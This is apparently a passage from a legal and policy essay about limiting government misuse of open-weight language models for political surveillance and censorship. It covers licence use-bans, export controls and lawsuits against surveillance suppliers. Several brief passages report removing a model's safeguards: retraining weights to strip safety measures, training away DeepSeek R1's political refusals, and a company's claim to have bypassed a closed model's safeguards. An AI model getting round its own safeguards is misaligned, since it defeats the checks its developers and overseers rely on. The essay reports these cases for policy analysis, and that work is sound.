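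The provider could rely on copyright in the program that runs the weights, but the contractor can run them with other software. The provider could also claim that the weights contain copies of texts it owns. AI companies are unlikely to make this argument, because it would support the authors who sue them with much the same claim about their own books.

The remaining option is contract law. American courts usually enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, and usually refuse to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. The official download pages for Llama require a click. A claim under a valid contract may still fail, however, because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims.

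Courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract claims. In 1996, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a federal appeals court upheld a contractual ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who made it. In 2022 another appeals court rejected the lyrics site Genius's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court thought its contract claim was really about copying. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected claims by the social network X against a company that collected public posts, warning that X was trying to create a private copyright system. Llama's and Gemma's terms both require disputes to be heard in California.

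Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition, such as a ban on using a model's answers to train a rival, to be the hardest to enforce. Bans on harmful use are more likely to be enforceable because they protect something other than control over copying. The California judge said that privacy laws could survive, so a ban on monitoring people without their consent may be one of the stronger clauses.

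To escape preemption, a provider's contract claim should concern what the contractor did with Heron, not the copying of Heron. A copyright claim generally requires the provider to show that the broken term was a condition connected to copying. A ban on political monitoring therefore suits a contract claim better, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

Other laws offer little help. The US Supreme Court decided in 2021 that misusing lawful access to a computer is not in itself hacking. Henderson and Lemley doubt that hacking law covers someone who retrains a model to remove its safeguards, because the provider has already handed over the whole model. AI companies also have a reason to avoid testing their terms in court. Many trained their models on websites whose terms forbade it, and a ruling that enforced an AI company's terms could strengthen those websites' case against the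 company.

Henderson and Lemley accept, however, that some specific terms may be enforceable against a user who actually agreed to them, particularly in courts that follow the 1996 decision. They would prefer legislatures to forbid harmful uses. In 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that made fake sexual images with open models under state law, rather than under a model's licence.

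That solution suits fake sexual images much better than repression. A legislature is unlikely to outlaw its own ministry's dashboard, and a private ban is attractive because it does not need that legislature's consent. But a law in the provider's country could achieve some of the same effects with stronger penalties, and the government there would be accountable to voters for it.

### Suing a police contractor

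Suppose a Californian company had published Heron under terms like Gemma's older ones, plus a ban on ranking people by political opinion for the police. A leak then reveals the contractor's dashboard, including the prompt and the weights. The provider compares the weights with its own and shows that they descend from Heron. A provider would not usually have this much evidence. McDuff and colleagues find that tools for detecting breaches are "severely lacking", since software can recognise licensed code but cannot easily detect what someone does with it. Meta provides an email address for reporting breaches of Llama's policy, but somebody has to know about a breach to report it.

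The provider next has to show that the contractor agreed to the terms. If an employee downloaded Heron from the official page, the hosting platform may have a record of the click, but the contractor could say that the employee used a private account or had no authority to sign for the company. Usually, though, the contractor copied the modified model from another page. If that page showed the terms and required a click, the contractor probably has a contract with the modifier. The modifier could have written the contract to let Heron's provider enforce the ban, but few small firms would think to do so.

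If the modifier left the terms out, the provider has a good claim against it for breaking its promise to pass the ban on. But the modifier never meant to help the police and cannot switch the dashboard off. The provider could try to hold the contractor to the terms by pointing to its statement that anyone who uses Heron accepts them, but a court would ask how the contractor was supposed to have seen that statement.

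Without a contract, the provider must rely on copyright, which faces the objections about authorship and about whether the licence's conditions are connected to copying. The copying also took place on a foreign server, where American copyright law normally doesn't apply. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who also doubt that copyright protects weights in Canada and the EU, so suing there may raise the same problem.

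Even if the provider has a contract, it may struggle to enforce it abroad. Llama's and Gemma's terms give Californian courts exclusive jurisdiction, which is convenient for the provider, but the contractor can ignore the case and lose by default. To seize money or computers in the contractor's own country, the provider then has to ask a court there to recognise the judgment. Judges who depend on the government may not want to help a foreign company dismantle a police system.

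The ministry could also claim immunity. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, American courts generally cannot hear claims against a foreign state, but there are exceptions, including one for commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The provider would argue that the case falls under this exception because it concerns a broken software licence, while the ministry would say it concerns policing, which only states do. The provider might add that the ministry waived its immunity by accepting a Californian court, and the ministry would answer that no official with the power to waive it ever saw the terms. The contractor is the better defendant because a private contractor normally can't claim the state's own immunity under the Act, though a company that the state mostly owns may be able to.

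Even if the provider wins its case outright, little may change. Both Meta's and Google's terms require a user to delete the model once the company ends the agreement, but nobody can check whether the ministry has deleted its copy. Contract damages normally compensate the claimant for its loss, and the provider gave Heron away for free, so it may have little financial loss to show. It could claim harm to its reputation, but that is difficult to quantify. The people the police arrested are not parties to the licence, so they would receive nothing under it and would have to base any claims on other law.

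Llama's licence requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of Llama. If victims sued Meta, it could try to recover its costs, which could be substantial, from a contractor that had accepted the licence. The agreement doesn't list this duty among the terms that survive termination, so Meta might want to consider whether ending the licence too early would put this protection at risk.

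A court order matters most if the contractor has something to lose abroad, such as servers rented from an American cloud company, money in a European bank or the prospect of selling customer-service software in Japan. A contractor that works only for its country's interior ministry, owns its machines and is paid in local currency can probably ignore the order.

### Whether use bans are worth having

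The open-source movement objects to use bans on principle. It considers the freedom to run software for any purpose basic, so a licence that forbids some purposes does not meet its definition of open source, however reasonable the bans are. In practice, someone who combines several models also has to comply with every model's policy, and Klyman found that the policies differ widely. Users also have to trust a company's judgement about what is harmful, and the nine bans on political content suggest that companies' judgement is not always good for political speech.

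Bans can hinder people trying to undo censorship. Llama 4's policy forbids anyone to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, so Perplexity needed no permission to train away the model's political refusals. If DeepSeek had instead used Llama 4's wording and described those refusals as a safety measure, Perplexity could have broken the licence. Henderson and Lemley add that such clauses discourage honest researchers, who tend to take them seriously, but do little to stop people who act in bad faith.

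The main argument for keeping bans is that they may influence the many users who are neither police contractors nor activists. Klyman expects private companies to comply with the terms of open models because they dislike even small legal risks. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company may obey a term of doubtful enforceability to avoid an expensive dispute. A software firm in Nairobi that receives an enquiry from a security agency could show the agency Heron's licence and decline the work without accusing anyone of repression. An engineer at the firm could also cite the ban in the licence to object to the work.

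A ban also gives a hosting platform a reason to act quickly. If a modifier advertises a version of Heron for finding dissidents, the provider can report a licence breach instead of asking the platform to make its own judgement about human rights. The platform can remove the page without waiting for a court to decide whether copyright covers weights. Staff must still read the complaint, and Klyman cites research showing that Hugging Face and GitHub struggle to enforce even their own policies across thousands of models.

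Providers and legislators can easily expect too much of a ban. Klyman describes acceptable use policies as a way of shifting responsibility from developers to users. A provider that ignores a credible report and then points to its policy has not carried out due diligence. California's AI Transparency Act also relies on licences. Certain providers must require their licensees to preserve a system's ability to label AI-made content, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed that ability. Revoking the licence does not stop the licensee from running weights it has already downloaded.

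Whether a general-purpose model's licence is Apache 2.0 or includes a short, specific ban on political monitoring will make little difference to a ministry with its own engineers. The ban is more useful against contractors with foreign customers and assets, and it will have little effect on honest users if it is narrow enough not to cover researchers or people removing censorship. A provider that prefers Apache 2.0 for the weights can still put the ban in its contracts for hosting, technical support and custom training, and can stop those services without going to court if a customer breaks the ban.

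## Export controls on surveillance technology and published weights

An export control applies without anyone's agreement, whereas a provider that sues over a broken licence has to show that the contractor agreed to it. The government punishes suppliers that export without a permit, so the control can work even when the customer is a ministry that ignores foreign courts. Governments already restrict exports of some surveillance equipment, but they have mostly left out anything the public can download.

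### From classification to penalty

Cremean (2026) describes export controls as restrictions on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders, so emailing a file abroad can be an export.

The exporter first checks whether the item is on a control list, which describes items by their technical features. A listed item needs a licence for some or all destinations. If the item isn't listed, the exporter still has to check who will receive it and what they will use it for, because an end-use control can require a licence anyway.

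The licence application names the item, the buyer, the final user and the purpose. Officials may ask the final user for a signed statement. They can then refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as a ban on resale. In the United States, anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

These controls assume that the exporter knows the customer. Heron's provider could describe its model on the form, but for a public upload it would have to leave the buyer, the final user and the purpose blank.

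### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Most Western control lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states set up in 1996 and which now has 42 members. The members agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The arrangement is not a treaty. Each member puts the lists into its own law and decides export licence applications itself.

The members added surveillance tools to the lists in stages, starting in 2011 with equipment that intercepts mobile phones. In 2013, after the Arab uprisings had revealed that several governments had European surveillance technology, they added systems for delivering spyware and monitoring internet traffic. In 2019 they added software that police use to analyse communications data from telecoms companies.

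The 2013 entry on internet monitoring shows how narrow such descriptions are. It covers only systems that work on a large operator's network, analyse the traffic by application, extract content and data about the messages, and index the results. The systems must also be designed to search for a person by details such as a name or email address, and to map that person's contacts. The entry exempts systems designed for marketing or managing network quality.

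The ministry's dashboard copies public posts and uses Heron to label them. Neither the 2013 entry nor the 2019 entry covers it, because it doesn't tap an operator's network or receive anything from a telecoms company. The members could write a new entry for such dashboards. China is not a member, but Russia is, and it could block the entry because the members decide by consensus.

### Article 5 of the EU regulation

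The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) can cover surveillance tools that are not on a control list. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, earlier EU rules had three "catch-all" controls on unlisted items, all concerning weapons or military use. Article 5 of the 2021 regulation added a fourth, for surveillance. Whether it applies depends on the item, its use and what the exporter knows.

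The item must be a cyber-surveillance item. WorldECR's *EU Council approves new guidelines on cyber-surveillance export controls* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the guidelines that the Council of the EU approved in October 2024, the item must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it can have other uses. Surveillance is covert if the people affected can't readily notice it. This can include collecting data in a public place and then using it for a purpose those people don't know about. The same reasoning could extend to police secretly using public posts to rank critics.

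The use must be connected with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The EU's rules on arms exports define internal repression to include torture, arbitrary detention and other major violations of the rights in the Covenant. Jailing people for lawful criticism fits that definition. Merely deleting their posts is a weaker case, because officials might not consider it a major violation.

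An exporter needs a licence if the national authority tells it that the item is or may be meant for such a use. If the exporter learns this through its own due diligence, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Exporters* points out that Article 5 therefore places part of the burden of detection on companies. Under the guidelines, an exporter is "aware" only if it actually knows of the intended misuse. A mere possibility is not enough, but the exporter can't protect itself by declining to look. Member states may also require notification when an exporter has grounds for suspicion.

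Article 5's definition covers surveillance but not censorship, which is a large gap here. A system that identifies who wrote critical posts may be a cyber-surveillance item, but a chatbot trained to avoid discussing the opposition party almost certainly isn't, because it doesn't monitor anyone.

### The American rules and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover items in or from the United States and some foreign products that contain American technology. The regulations' control list includes the Wassenaar entries. Unlisted items can go to most buyers in most countries without a licence.

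Human rights affect US export controls mainly in two ways. Since 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered them when deciding almost all licence applications. BIS can also put a company or agency on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send the listed party any item the regulations cover. BIS listed Chinese police bodies and the camera maker Hikvision in 2019 over the repression of Uyghurs, and the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in 2021. In 2023 it amended the regulations to say that protecting human rights anywhere in the world can be a ground for listing.

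A listing restricts what a company can buy but does not directly affect what it sells. It puts pressure on companies that depend on American suppliers.

### Sandvine

Sandvine, a Canadian company, makes equipment that internet providers install in their networks to inspect traffic. Data crosses the internet in packets, each with an address and some content, and ordinary network equipment needs only the address to forward them. Sandvine's equipment uses deep packet inspection, which examines more of each packet to identify the application or website it belongs to, and can then slow down, block or redirect the traffic. An internet provider can use this to keep video calls smooth when the network is busy, but a government can use it to block a newspaper or redirect a critic's phone to a page that installs spyware.

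The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported in 2018 that Sandvine devices appeared to be redirecting users in Turkey to spyware, and that similar devices in Egypt were blocking human rights and news sites. In 2020 Sandvine ended its business with Belarus after the authorities cut off much of the internet during a disputed presidential election. In 2023 Citizen Lab traced an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, who planned to run for president of Egypt, to a device probably made by Sandvine.

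In February 2024, BIS added Sandvine to the Entity List. BIS said it did so because the Egyptian government used Sandvine's products for mass web monitoring and censorship, and to target political figures and human rights activists (BIS 2024). Sandvine says it provides "Quality of Experience" products, and the Wassenaar entry on internet monitoring exempts that purpose. The Entity List let BIS act on how customers had used the equipment, regardless of its classification.

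The company changed its leadership and began withdrawing from countries it considered undemocratic. When BIS removed it from the list on 21 October 2024, Sandvine had left 32 countries and was leaving another 24, according to BIS's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). It had also hired human rights experts and promised part of its profits to protecting rights online. Sandvine (2024) said it would sell its technology only in democratic countries. It still had until March 2025 to leave Egypt.

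In *Proceed with caution* (2024), the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the reforms as evidence that campaigning and targeted sanctions can change a company's behaviour. But the group thought it was too early to know whether Sandvine would keep its commitments, and worried that the decision would encourage BIS to delist other companies prematurely.

The listing put Sandvine under pressure for eight months, and the company responded by giving up customers. This mattered because network equipment needs support and updates, which a departing supplier can stop providing. If BIS listed Heron's provider, the provider might promise never to deal with the ministry again, but the ministry would still have its copy. Listing the contractor makes more sense, since it may want American chips or cloud services. But the contractor could still lawfully download American open models, because the regulations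 don't cover published software.

### The State Department's guidance for sellers

Many products that can be used for surveillance need no export licence. In September 2020 the US State Department published voluntary guidance for American companies that sell such products, or related services, to foreign governments or to private buyers with close ties to those governments. The guidance applies the UN Guiding Principles to these sales and covers products whose surveillance capabilities are unintended.

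Before a sale, the company should examine how a customer could misuse the product. It should check the human rights record of the agency that will use it, whether the country's surveillance and speech laws are consistent with the Covenant, and who the distributors and resellers are. Warning signs include laws that punish criticism of the government and an agency with a history of targeting journalists. The company can then refuse the sale, remove features, or add contract terms against misuse. After the sale, it should keep watching for abuse, run a complaints channel, and report publicly on its practices.

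A provider that adapts Heron for a ministry could follow all of this advice. One that only posts the weights has no buyer to investigate and no contract to write, but it can examine the possible misuse and remove features such as a ready-made label for dissent. The guidance carries no penalties, so it is most useful to a company that already wants to behave well, or to an employee who needs an official document to show a sales director.

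### Why published weights mostly escape

The notes to the EU's control list exclude software and technology "in the public domain", defined as "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Under this definition, which comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, copyright restrictions do not prevent an item from qualifying. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences let anyone pass the weights on, so models released under them should qualify easily.

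The American regulations are similar. Section 734.7 treats technology or software as published, and therefore outside the regulations, once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". One of its examples is "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". The exclusion applies even if a hostile army or a secret police force can visit the site.

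Both definitions create an awkward incentive not to screen users. A provider that screens everyone who wants Heron and forbids them to share it has restricted its dissemination and may lose the exemption, which it would keep if it screened nobody.

The exemption does not cover all published material, though so far American export law excludes only specific items. BIS still applies its regulations to certain files posted online for 3D-printing a gun, if a machine can use them directly. Some published encryption software also remains covered by the regulations unless the publisher notifies the government.

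### The January 2025 rule on model weights

BIS (2025) made the first general attempt to control weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which took effect on 13 January 2025. The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and required a licence to export them to any destination. BIS would presume approval for a group of allied countries and refusal everywhere else, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

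The new entry could not cover published weights because, as ArentFox Schiff explains, published software and technology are not subject to the regulations. It also generally excluded models derived from published weights, except some that developers had trained much further. BIS also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the resulting system for restricting a small class of closed models while leaving most open development unrestricted.

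The rule would have done little to limit political monitoring even without the exemption. The small Llama model named in the Qianyue code took an estimated 7 × 10²³ operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb, which is roughly 1/140 of the threshold.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

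### The law in late 2026

The same administration then imposed a much stricter control on two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards (*Scoop*, 2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), and four days later it withdrew the whole requirement.

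Commerce appears to have used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company privately and without a new regulation. Just Security calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. The order worked within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the letter would have come too late. A letter sent before publication might be more effective, since the weights would not yet count as published, but the provider could challenge it as a restriction on speech.

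The US government has treated open models more lightly. The administration's voluntary safety review for advanced models reportedly exempts American open-weight models, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). A campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies helped win the exemption, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). The government had not published the review's framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders did not know which models it covered. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for Chinese companies allegedly training on American models' answers. A new rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, issued on 15 November (BIS, 2026), could make it harder for a foreign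 contractor to rent computing power for training, but it does not restrict the publication of weights.

China has moved closer to regulating open releases. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so Qwen and R1 weights already online would stay outside the controls.

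New open releases of restricted technology would need a licence, but it would be easy to get. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a ministry spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, with approval granted practically on filing. According to the translation in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the restricted models would be those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, those with at least two trillion parameters, and those among the world's ten best on public tests. Installing such a model on a customer's machines abroad would count as an export, but serving it from China through an app or API would not.

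The proposal's registration requirement applied immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before sending any of the listed technologies abroad, and to state the recipient, destination and intended use. A week later, the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

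The ministry's stated worries include malicious software that could attack critical infrastructure, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the Chinese proposal in the context of China's competition with the United States. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) had already argued that fear of dissidents was unlikely to make Beijing stop open releases, because it watches the domestic internet closely and Chinese models have some political discipline built in. Since the proposal is not aimed at preventing repression, a Chinese official deciding on a licence would have little reason to ask whether a foreign government ministry planned to use the model against its critics.

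### An interception system, a custom model and a public download

Three exports to the same interior ministry show where these rules apply. The first is a system that taps an internet provider's network and maps people's contacts. The second is a version of Heron that the provider has trained, under contract, to find critics and delete their posts. The third is the original Heron, which is free to everyone.

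| | Interception system | Custom model for the ministry | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a control list | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Exporter knows the user and purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU result | Licence needed | Exporter must notify, if the model is designed for covert surveillance | No licence |
| US result | Licence needed | Usually no licence, unless BIS has listed the ministry or sends the provider a letter | Outside the regulations |

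The custom model is the hardest case. Because it finds critics, it falls within Article 5 if the authorities accept that secretly analysing public posts is covert surveillance. If the ministry had ordered a model that only deleted posts and kept no record of who wrote them, a French provider could probably deliver it without telling anyone. An American provider could probably deliver either version to most countries. The weights would be subject to the American regulations because they are not public, but nothing on the control list describes them. This gap is serious because a provider that trains a model for a ministry to find critics is plainly contributing to the harm under the Guiding Principles.

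The provider might also try to avoid export controls by posting the custom model online and telling the ministry where to find it. This would probably work in the United States. It is riskier in the EU, where making software available electronically to people abroad counts as an export. The public-domain exclusion is in the notes to the control list, but Article 5 covers unlisted items and contains no such exclusion. On an untested reading of the regulation, a provider that designed a model for covert surveillance and knew which ministry wanted it might therefore still have to notify the authorities. This reading would not affect an ordinary release of Heron, which nobody designed for surveillance.

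### Whether export controls should cover publication

*Beyond the Binary* stresses that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. The case for controlling publication begins with this fact, because a government that wants any say over who gets a model has to act before the upload.

MacCarthy argues that a ban could be enforced because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, and all of these companies are subject to American law. Some illegal copies would still circulate, as illegal guns do under gun bans, but ordinary businesses would avoid them. For users outside American jurisdiction, MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical risks that both countries want to reduce.

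This argument is reasonable for biological weapons but applies poorly to political monitoring. An interior ministry has its own servers and would not be deterred if a model's weights were illegal in California. It could also download a Chinese model from ModelScope. China does not share the United States' interest in keeping monitoring tools away from police forces, since its own police are among the documented users.

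Export controls also do not cover domestic repression. A Chinese ministry that downloads Qwen from a Chinese platform is not importing or exporting anything. An essay in Just Security argues more generally that controls on open models do little about domestic misuse, and that they would require providers to check every user's identity, which would destroy open access. Like gated downloads, identity checks would hurt journalists and exiles more than the ministry, which would lose little if the marginal-effect argument is right.

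Companies that build on open models have economic objections too. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August argues that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. These groups have money at stake, but the US government's telecommunications agency had similar concerns. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warns that restricting American weights could have unpredictable effects, including a more fragmented internet, and says that sharing them could strengthen ties with allies. It also accepts that foreign governments could use open American models to improve their military and intelligence services.

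Free speech protections are a further obstacle in the United States. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption code online. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and that requiring official permission to publish it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide again. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

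Free speech law may treat weights differently from source code, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading code but nobody can read seven billion numbers set by an automated process. On the other hand, people publish weights, like code, so that others can study and build on them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections regardless. When American courts have allowed officials to license speech, they have required clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Export licensing does poorly on that test because the law gives officials wide discretion and shields most of their decisions from ordinary judicial review.

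People who want to protect political speech should hesitate before letting any government license the publication of general-purpose models. A government could use the power to block models that might help foreign police to also block those that discuss a massacre too freely. China's draft promises automatic approval for open releases, but a ministry that processes the applications could later begin to refuse them.

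Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For political monitoring, the obvious ones are custom training, technical support and specialised products for foreign security agencies. The provider knows its customer, officials can examine an application, and refusing a licence denies the agency something it does not already have. The EU could add censorship to Article 5, and the United States could adopt a similar end-use control for unlisted software and services. Neither change would require a licence to publish Heron or stop an agency whose own engineers can adapt the public version.

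## Lawsuits against companies that supplied surveillance tools

Refusing an export licence can prevent a sale, but it doesn't help someone the police have already arrested. Suppose Heron flags a teacher's posts, the ministry's police jail and beat the teacher, and the teacher later escapes abroad. Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits over such abuse, so the teacher's lawyers would look for a company to sue. The closest precedents are lawsuits against companies that sold network equipment, spyware and interception systems.

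### The Golden Shield

In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party began a violent campaign against Falun Gong, a spiritual movement with an estimated 70 to 100 million followers. The Party and the police wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to identify followers from their internet use. China could not yet build one, so the Party and the police approached Western companies, including Cisco, a network equipment maker based in California.

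*Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, describes the victims' allegations. They say Cisco won contracts to design much of the system. Its engineers allegedly built a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity typical of Falun Gong followers, and linked it to databases that police across the country could search. These databases held each follower's contacts, family details and interrogation records. Cisco allegedly later added an email tool that it marketed as able to recognise the pictures followers sent one another. The victims also say that Cisco included Falun Gong signatures in regular software upgrades and trained both the police and Office 610, the Party body in charge of the persecution.

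No court has tested these allegations at trial. The judges assumed they were true in order to decide whether the case could go ahead.

### The 2011 filing and the 2023 revival

Thirteen Chinese nationals and one American citizen sued Cisco in 2011. They said the police had found them through the Golden Shield, and that officials had then detained and tortured them or their relatives. They accused Cisco of aiding and abetting the torture.

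The Chinese plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". The American, Charles Lee, sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which makes an individual who "subjects" someone to torture liable for damages.

A district judge dismissed the case in 2014. In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived the claims against Cisco under the first statute and Lee's claim under the second. It applied the usual international test for aiding a crime, which requires knowingly giving help that has a substantial effect on the crime.

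To show a substantial effect, the plaintiffs said the police could not have detected them without the Golden Shield. The judges also gave weight to the fact that China had no equivalent technology when Cisco supplied its own. Cisco replied that the police could have used its products lawfully. The court answered that a product with lawful uses can still assist a crime, and cited the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, whose help to armed groups in Sierra Leone had included satellite phones.

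To show that Cisco knew about the persecution, the plaintiffs alleged that a company presentation listed it among the project's main purposes, using the Party's own word for it. Shareholders had also proposed resolutions about such abuses in seven different years. Two other appeals courts require that the supplier acted with the purpose of helping the crime, not just with knowledge of it. The Ninth Circuit thought the allegations would probably meet that test too, because Cisco had allegedly tailored its work to the persecution to win the contracts.

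### The Supreme Court's decision of 23 June 2026

Cisco asked the Supreme Court to decide whether knowledge was enough, but the Court's order listing the questions it would decide, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), left that one out. The justices agreed to decide only whether either statute allows claims for aiding and abetting.

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the Alien Tort Statute nor the Torture Victim Protection Act allows suits for aiding torture. Justice Barrett, writing for a majority of six, explained that the Alien Tort Statute gives courts power to hear a case but doesn't give anyone a right to sue. In 2004 the Court had left room for judges to create such rights for a few grave violations of international law. The majority ended that practice, reasoning that these cases always risk interfering with foreign policy and that creating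 a right to sue is a job for Congress. Since nobody can sue for torture under the Alien Tort Statute, nobody can sue for aiding it either, so the ruling protects foreign torturers as well as their suppliers from claims under that statute.

The majority read the Torture Victim Protection Act just as strictly. It reasoned that to "subject" someone to torture is to cause them to undergo it, whereas an accomplice may be several steps removed from the torture. The Act also does not mention aiding and abetting.

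The Court voted 6–3 on the Alien Tort Statute and 8–1 on the torture statute, because Justices Jackson and Kagan accepted the result on the latter, though not all of the reasoning. Justice Sotomayor dissented on both, arguing that the majority had overruled the 2004 decision without admitting it, and that a company that equips a torture chamber does subject people to torture.

Sotomayor makes a good case that foreign policy was a weak reason to stop this suit. Congress and several administrations had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the case. But the majority's other reason, that only Congress should create rights to sue, would apply even to a suit that improved relations with China.

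The decision soon affected other cases. In August 2026, another appeals court threw out a $42 million verdict that three men tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had won against an American military contractor, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

### Which claims remain

| Claim | After the decision | Use against a model provider |
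|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute, for torture, arbitrary detention and other modern violations | Closed | None |
| Alien Tort Statute, for piracy, attacks on ambassadors and breaches of safe conduct | Left alone | None |
| Torture Victim Protection Act, for aiding torture | Closed | None |
| Torture Victim Protection Act, against a person who tortures or orders torture | Open | Almost none, and never against a company |
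| State or foreign tort law | Open | Possible, but the claimant must prove complicity |
| Federal laws on terrorism or trafficking | Open | Only in unusual cases |
| A new law passed by Congress | Open | Depends on its terms |

Batt (2026) writes in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* that the Court all but eliminated these two statutes as ways to hold technology companies accountable. EarthRights, a group that brings human rights cases, stresses in its *Statement on the Supreme Court's Decision in Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* that companies can still face claims under other laws. Both are right, and EarthRights points to recent verdicts in which American juries found Chiquita, a fruit company that paid Colombian paramilitaries, liable under Colombian law and BNP Paribas, a bank that served Sudan's government, liable under Swiss law.

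Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) lists the remaining federal statutes, but they are poorly suited to cases about political monitoring. The Anti-Terrorism Act lets American victims sue those who aided attacks by designated terrorist organisations, and few interior ministries have that designation. The trafficking statute could be relevant if the police sent critics to forced labour.

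The Cisco plaintiffs are now relying on the state-law claims in their suit, for assault, battery and false imprisonment. They argue that the Alien Tort Statute still lets a federal court hear those claims. Cisco says that they raised this argument too late and that the Constitution doesn't allow it. Both sides filed briefs with the Ninth Circuit on 2 September 2026, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. If Cisco wins on this point, the plaintiffs will have to start again in a state court, some 15 years after they first sued. In either court, a judge may also have to decide whether Californian or Chinese law governs the claims.

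State law also covers fewer harms than human rights law. A beaten prisoner can sue for battery, but someone whose only harm was that a platform deleted their post on a ministry's orders would struggle to find a tort that applies.

### Why knowing about misuse is not enough

Two recent Supreme Court decisions show how American judges distinguish accomplices from ordinary suppliers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under the Anti-Terrorism Act. They said the companies' algorithms recommended the group's posts, and that the companies had known for years that it recruited and raised money on their platforms.

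The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They held that an accomplice must consciously and culpably take part in a wrong to help it succeed. The companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms matched all kinds of content to whoever seemed likely to want it. Nothing tied the companies to the nightclub attack. Failing to remove the group's accounts was also not enough, because the law seldom treats inaction as assistance unless there is a duty to act. The Court did not require a link to one particular crime in every case, but it required more deliberate help when the link was weaker.

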